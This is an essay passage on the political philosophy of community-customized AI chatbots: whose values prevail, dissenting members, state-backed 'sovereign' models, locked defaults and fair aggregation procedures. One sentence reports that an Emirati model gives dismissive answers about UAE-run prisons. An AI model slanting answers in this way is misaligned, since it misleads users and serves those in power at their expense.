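All the difficulties of combining preferences can reappear inside each group that customizes a model. A parish of 400 people is easier to satisfy than the world, but some members want a prayer in every message and others find that intrusive. The parish has to decide whether the priest, a committee or a vote settles the matter. A national broadcaster has the same problem with millions of people.

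Small groups have advantages. Their members can talk to one another, explain an unusual request and revise a rule that turns out badly. Members of the Second Life Project, for example, agreed on a rule about parole officers that a national panel might never have considered. A bad decision also affects fewer people. Aggregating preferences is therefore a smaller and probably easier problem, at least in groups whose members take part. A ministry that picks values for a whole country gets few of these benefits.

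### Members who disagree with their own group

Letting communities decide can leave some members worse off than if a distant releaser had decided. Okin gives an example from Indian family law, which different religious communities control for their own members, in a 2001 talk, *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* A Muslim woman's husband, a successful lawyer, divorced her after 40 years of marriage and left her with no income at 73. The Supreme Court ordered him to support her. After an outcry over the court's interference in Muslim law, the government passed an act in 1986 that reversed the decision, protecting the community's autonomy at her expense.

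Okin also questions how much the freedom to leave can achieve. She draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's argument that how easily people can leave a relationship affects how much say they have while they stay. If a husband can divorce easily and his wife can't, he has more power in their arguments throughout the marriage, even if she never tries to leave. Something similar could happen with a community's model. Members with money, privacy and a second language can quietly use another chatbot, so the people who set the model's values have more reason to listen to them than to members who have no alternative.

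In *Exit, freedom and gender*, Kukathas (2013) argues that the value of exit depends on the group a person would leave, the society they would enter, and their own role and status. The woman in the earlier example who has lost her faith might open another chatbot in seconds if she has her own phone, but not if her brother checks it. And a better chatbot wouldn't make it safe to tell her parents. In *Living According to Conscience*, Baccarini and Perhat share Kukathas's aim of protecting freedom of conscience but argue that his theory doesn't protect it well enough. Norton, who is more sympathetic, still describes Kukathas as unusual among liberals in treating free association and exit as sufficient.

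The philosopher Will Kymlicka offers a way to separate the acceptable cases from the rest. *Multiculturalism as Fairness* (Kukathas, 2002), a critical survey of his work, explains that he distinguishes two kinds of claim a group can make. External protections shield the group from decisions of the larger society, while internal restrictions stop its members from questioning its authorities and practices. Kymlicka argues that liberals should accept some external protections and reject internal restrictions.

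A mosque that changes a chatbot's secular default so that it can discuss grief in Islamic terms is seeking an external protection. If the mosque also stops the chatbot from telling members that other views exist, it is imposing an internal restriction. Many cases fall between the two. For example, a chatbot that always recommends seeing a cleric first protects a tradition but also puts pressure on members who doubt it. A reviewer can still use the distinction to check whether a customization limits what members can ask or learn.

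Defenders of self-government can reply that outsiders have often done harm while claiming to rescue women from their communities. A minority that suffers discrimination may reasonably distrust values imposed by a foreign company or a hostile government. Many women in such a group may also want its norms and resent being treated as victims. These points count strongly against a releaser writing detailed rules for everybody, but only weakly against asking the group's women what they want. Okin argues that anyone who claims rights for a group should make sure its women are consulted. A platform could ask deployers who claim to represent a community to show who took part in choosing the model's values, though somebody would have to check the answers.

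### Who speaks for a culture?

Governments and companies can build models for a culture without much evidence that its members chose the values. In *Varied Moral World*, Parekh summarises Okin's worry about treating self-proclaimed leaders, who are almost always men, as a minority culture's only spokesmen. A model can give such a spokesman a much larger audience. Zetrix, a private company, presents NurAI as aligned with Shariah, though Muslims disagree among themselves about much of what it tells them.

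States also fund many local models. Gordon (2026) reports in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice* that Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, has introduced an Arabic model built by the Chinese developer MiniMax. Arabic is the language of more than twenty countries, whose people have never chosen Saudi Arabia to represent them. South Korea's government is running a competition to find the best Korean model.

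None of this shows that a government has rewritten these models' values. According to Gordon, the motives are mostly to build a local industry, keep data in the country or avoid dependence on a foreign supplier that could cut off access. But governments can influence what models say, as China does openly by testing public chatbots, and local ownership makes this easier. The Emirati university's model gives dismissive answers in Arabic about UAE-run prisons, which shows how local control can serve those in power.

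A defender of local models could answer that foreign control isn't neutral either. Without a Saudi or Korean model, people there would use one tuned by an American or Chinese company, which they can't vote out. Open weights also let exiles, opposition groups and universities make competing models in the same language. That is a substantial safeguard against political capture where people are free to run and use those models, but a much weaker one where the government can license one model and block the others, which is also where capture is most likely.

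### Groups that can't afford to customize

Anyone may download an open model, but groups differ greatly in what they can do with it. Gordon reports that the Hong Kong company Votee AI trained its Cantonese model for about $250,000. That is far less than the billions the largest developers spend, and Cantonese has about 80 million speakers to share the cost. Most parishes could not afford that sum, and neither could many communities whose languages have a few thousand speakers.

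Regional projects face this too. Levy Daniel notes that Latam-GPT depends on Amazon's computing infrastructure as well as Meta's model. Its public chat interface, Copuchat, which collects training data for Latam-GPT, runs on an OpenAI model. She asks who in the region will have the computing power and engineers to build on the project's datasets once they are available. As of May 2026, Latam-GPT's developers hadn't said who would pay for the next stage.

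Designs that are meant to share power can also favour groups that already have resources. Mukamakuza and Kato, in *A Participatory Governance Framework for Culturally Adaptive LLM Personalization*, propose that communities train their own adapters and contribute them to a shared model:

shared adapter = sum over communities of (community's weight × its adapter)

Each community's weight depends on how much it participates and how good its data is. Suppose two communities have the same number of members, but one has better internet access and contributes enough to get a weight of 0.9. The other then has a weight of 0.1 in the shared part, for reasons unrelated to how much its values matter. Each community would keep its own adapter, which limits the damage. Mukamakuza and Kato acknowledge that unequal digital access could produce unequal participation.

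Customization doesn't have to involve training. A parish, for example, can write a system prompt in an afternoon for free. But prompts usually shift a model only partway toward a group's preferences, and they work worst in languages the model handles badly, so the poorest groups would tend to get the weakest customization.

A better reply is to pay for customization for groups that can't afford it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar disagreement in political theory between Kukathas, who would leave minority groups free of state interference, and Kymlicka, who thinks they also need positive support. Kymlicka argues, in Kukathas's summary, that majorities can outbid and outvote minorities even when nobody intends harm. A state also can't stay neutral, because it has to run its schools in some language and choose public holidays.

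Releasers also have to choose a tokenizer, training languages and annotators, and each choice helps some communities more than others. Public money can correct some of this imbalance, as it did for Romansh in the Apertus project, but a government still has to decide which small groups to support.

### People who never use the model

Community self-government gives members and users a voice, but it does much less for other people a model affects. In the earlier example, the hospital and the nurse can both influence the condolence letter, but the bereaved family can't.

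Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, discuss the harder case of self-driving cars set to protect their passengers at the expense of pedestrians. Human drivers sometimes do this too, but their reactions vary, while the same setting in thousands of cars would systematically disadvantage pedestrians. If owners could customize the setting, most would have an obvious reason to choose their own safety, and pedestrians couldn't respond by taking their business to another company.

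*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines the legitimate stakeholders in a decision to include not just users but any group whose welfare or rights it materially affects, along with those who have relevant authority or must answer for the result. In one example, a hospital manager needs a quick briefing for the board about a contractor suspected of leaking a spreadsheet. The manager wants speed, but personalizing the model to the manager would not serve the patients' interest in privacy or the contractor's interest in not being accused prematurely.

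People who aren't users don't always need a vote on the model's values, because other institutions can protect them. Traffic law limits what a car's owner may choose, and privacy law limits what a hospital may put in a briefing. Leibo and colleagues expect communities' norms to affect outsiders, as when a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, and leave these conflicts to courts, legislatures and negotiation. This works well where the law already covers the harm, but it helps the bereaved family less, because a tactless letter is rarely illegal. They depend on the hospital to consult them or to respond when they complain.

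### Shared facts and common ground

If every community tunes its own model, people may get different accounts of the same events. People on one side of a war could read that a massacre was proven, while people on the other side read that it was staged. Models already give different answers in different languages, and deliberate customization could make those answers differ more.

Leibo and colleagues are in a difficult position because they largely reject the distinction between fact and opinion, yet still separate disagreements that better information might resolve from those that rest on incompatible values. They reject the distinction because cultures have different standards for accepting a claim, and they don't assume that people will converge on any kind of question. But a deployer needs some version of the separation. A parish can reasonably decide whether its chatbot offers prayer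 to someone with cancer, but having the chatbot give false survival rates for chemotherapy would be quite different.

But uniformity also has dangers. Sorensen and colleagues cite research that found more unfairness when many decision-makers use the same algorithm. Suppose each of five employers wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If they all use the same model, all five may reject the same 10%, whereas if their mistakes are independent, only one good applicant in 100,000 is rejected by all five. Similarly, if every chatbot in a society gives the same mistaken answer, fewer people will come across a reason to doubt it.

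A plausible compromise is to let communities change a model's tone, emphasis and moral advice but not the evidence it presents or its sources. Somebody then has to decide what counts as evidence. This is manageable for survival rates, but people who disagree about whether Taiwan is a country also disagree about which parts of the question are factual. In that case, a model can do little better than report who claims what.

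### Defaults that users can change and defaults they can't

Many of these objections are more serious when a deployer has locked a default. A user can override an unlocked default by asking, as when a bereaved person tells the chatbot to leave out religion and it does. A deployer locks a default by instructing or training the model to refuse such requests, or by filtering its replies. Anyone who can download the weights may be able to undo the lock, but users of a hosted service usually can't even see the instructions.

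Letting people change a default can remove more misfits than dividing them into finer groups does. In the two-country example, a single default is a misfit for half of all people. If 40% of those people change it, the share with a misfit falls to 30%, the same as with locked national defaults. If each country has its own changeable default and 40% of the people it doesn't fit change it, the share falls to 18%.

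People must notice a default before they can change it, and someone reading a chatbot's summary of a border dispute may not know that it leans one way. Asking the model for a change may also have only a limited effect, as Wedgwood and colleagues' tests of cultural prompts showed. Visible defaults, such as religious language, can therefore be much easier to change than a political slant.

Who can change the default also matters. If a father controls the settings of a family's account, his daughter can't change the default, even though the company calls it adjustable. The same is true of an employee whose manager writes the system prompt.

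Some locks are reasonable. A charity for people recovering from gambling addiction might sensibly keep its chatbot from discussing betting odds, even when a user insists. Its users have chosen a service with that limit, and they can find the odds elsewhere. By Steingrüber and Baum's reasoning, a lock is coercive when users have no other way to do what it blocks without great hardship. A locked religious viewpoint is therefore easier to justify on a parish website than on the only assistant a public hospital provides. The hospital could keep firm rules on safety and privacy, and any legal minimum, while still letting each family decide whether to read a prayer.

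### Ways of deciding who counts

Communities, companies and governments need some procedure for choosing the defaults that remain. The four main candidates give different results for the two countries, and each needs somebody to make a decision before it can start:

| Procedure | Result for the two countries | What somebody must decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A tie if everyone votes together, opposite defaults if each country votes separately | Who votes together |
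| Consent across groups | Neither default passes, though a rule to ask the user first might | Which groups can block a proposal |
| Individual choice | Everyone who makes a choice gets the default they prefer | Which options exist, and who chooses for people who aren't users |
| Fair treatment of claims | Depends on what each default costs the people it misfits | How strong each person's claim is |

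Majority voting is simple and familiar, but someone must first decide who gets to vote. A vote that ties when countries are pooled can give a clear result when each country is counted separately, and grouping the voters by different borders could change the result again.

Consent across groups, such as the group-aware consensus in CIP's project, protects minorities that the software or the organisers have recognised as groups. Steingrüber and Baum mention the objection that any search for universal agreement may produce only the lowest common denominator, which would be too little to govern a model's behaviour.

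Individual choice is best at matching a model to people's preferences when a decision affects only the user, as with tone, religious language and much personal advice. It can't settle how a hospital ranks patients or how a self-driving car responds to a pedestrian, because one user's choice could put other people at risk.

Treating claims fairly means considering what could be justified to each person affected. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse as fair, which doesn't require establishing which morality is true. One way to look for such principles is the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance. As *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* explains, people behind the veil choose principles for a society without knowing what position they will have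 in it, so they can't favour themselves. Someone who didn't know whether she would be devout, secular or newly bereaved might well choose a chatbot that asks before it mentions religion, since a short question is little trouble for anyone.

*A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel, 2025), a later account developed with Geoff Keeling, criticises the common aim of making AI helpful, honest and harmless, because that aim gives too little guidance when several parties are involved and doesn't justify the system to the people it affects. It argues that the principles should instead come from a fair process, and that they can vary with context. This leaves room for customization, but a community's own process would also have to be fair to the people its model affects.

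Weighing claims by strength can reverse a majority decision. Suppose 90 of a mosque's 100 members want its chatbot to send doubters to a cleric first, while 10 want it to help them directly because a cleric might tell their families. If direct help causes each of the 90 one unit of annoyance, the minority's combined claim is stronger whenever referral burdens each of the 10 by more than nine units. A risk of violence would surely count for more than nine. Without some agreement on the size of these burdens, though, each side can claim that its own are enormous.

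A weighted lottery is another way to respect people's claims, besides adding up what each person would lose. AI-Humanity's *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk abstract, draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and argues for some randomness in algorithmic decisions. Such a lottery can be fair when two people have claims to one job. It would be a poor way to decide whether a frightened person gets safe advice, and it is unnecessary when a chatbot can give different people different replies.

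Even a fair procedure rests on some prior judgement about fairness. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants (2024)* points out that people who propose rules for weighing everyone's claims must also ask who should write those rules, and it favours principles that people actively endorse and that come from fair public deliberation. Steingrüber and Baum note that deliberation needs rules of its own, such as giving each person an equal say. A religious community that trusts its clergy to interpret doctrine could reject that rule, and putting it to a vote wouldn't persuade them, because the vote would already assume it. Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgement with participation, and making sure that no single AI system, or set of similarly aligned ones, becomes unavoidable.

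Schuster and Kilov add that a fair vote on principles doesn't make the resulting model's decisions legitimate. People voting on whether a history of drug abuse should affect a patient's place on a transplant list know what they are choosing. But if people rate many individual cases and a model learns from the ratings, nobody can say in advance what rule it will learn. Steingrüber and Baum reply that preference tuning is a technique for putting values into a model, so it shouldn't be judged as a way of choosing them. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't ensure that the replies a community's members receive will follow the principle the community approved.

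Schuster and Kilov would close some of that gap after the vote by holding AI systems to account as societies do with unelected officials. People often accept a health official's decision because elected bodies oversee the official and because the official can give reasons that others may challenge. A hospital could do something similar by publishing the instructions it gives its letter-writing model and naming a person to handle complaints. A family that received an unwelcome prayer could then find out why and have the default changed for the next family.
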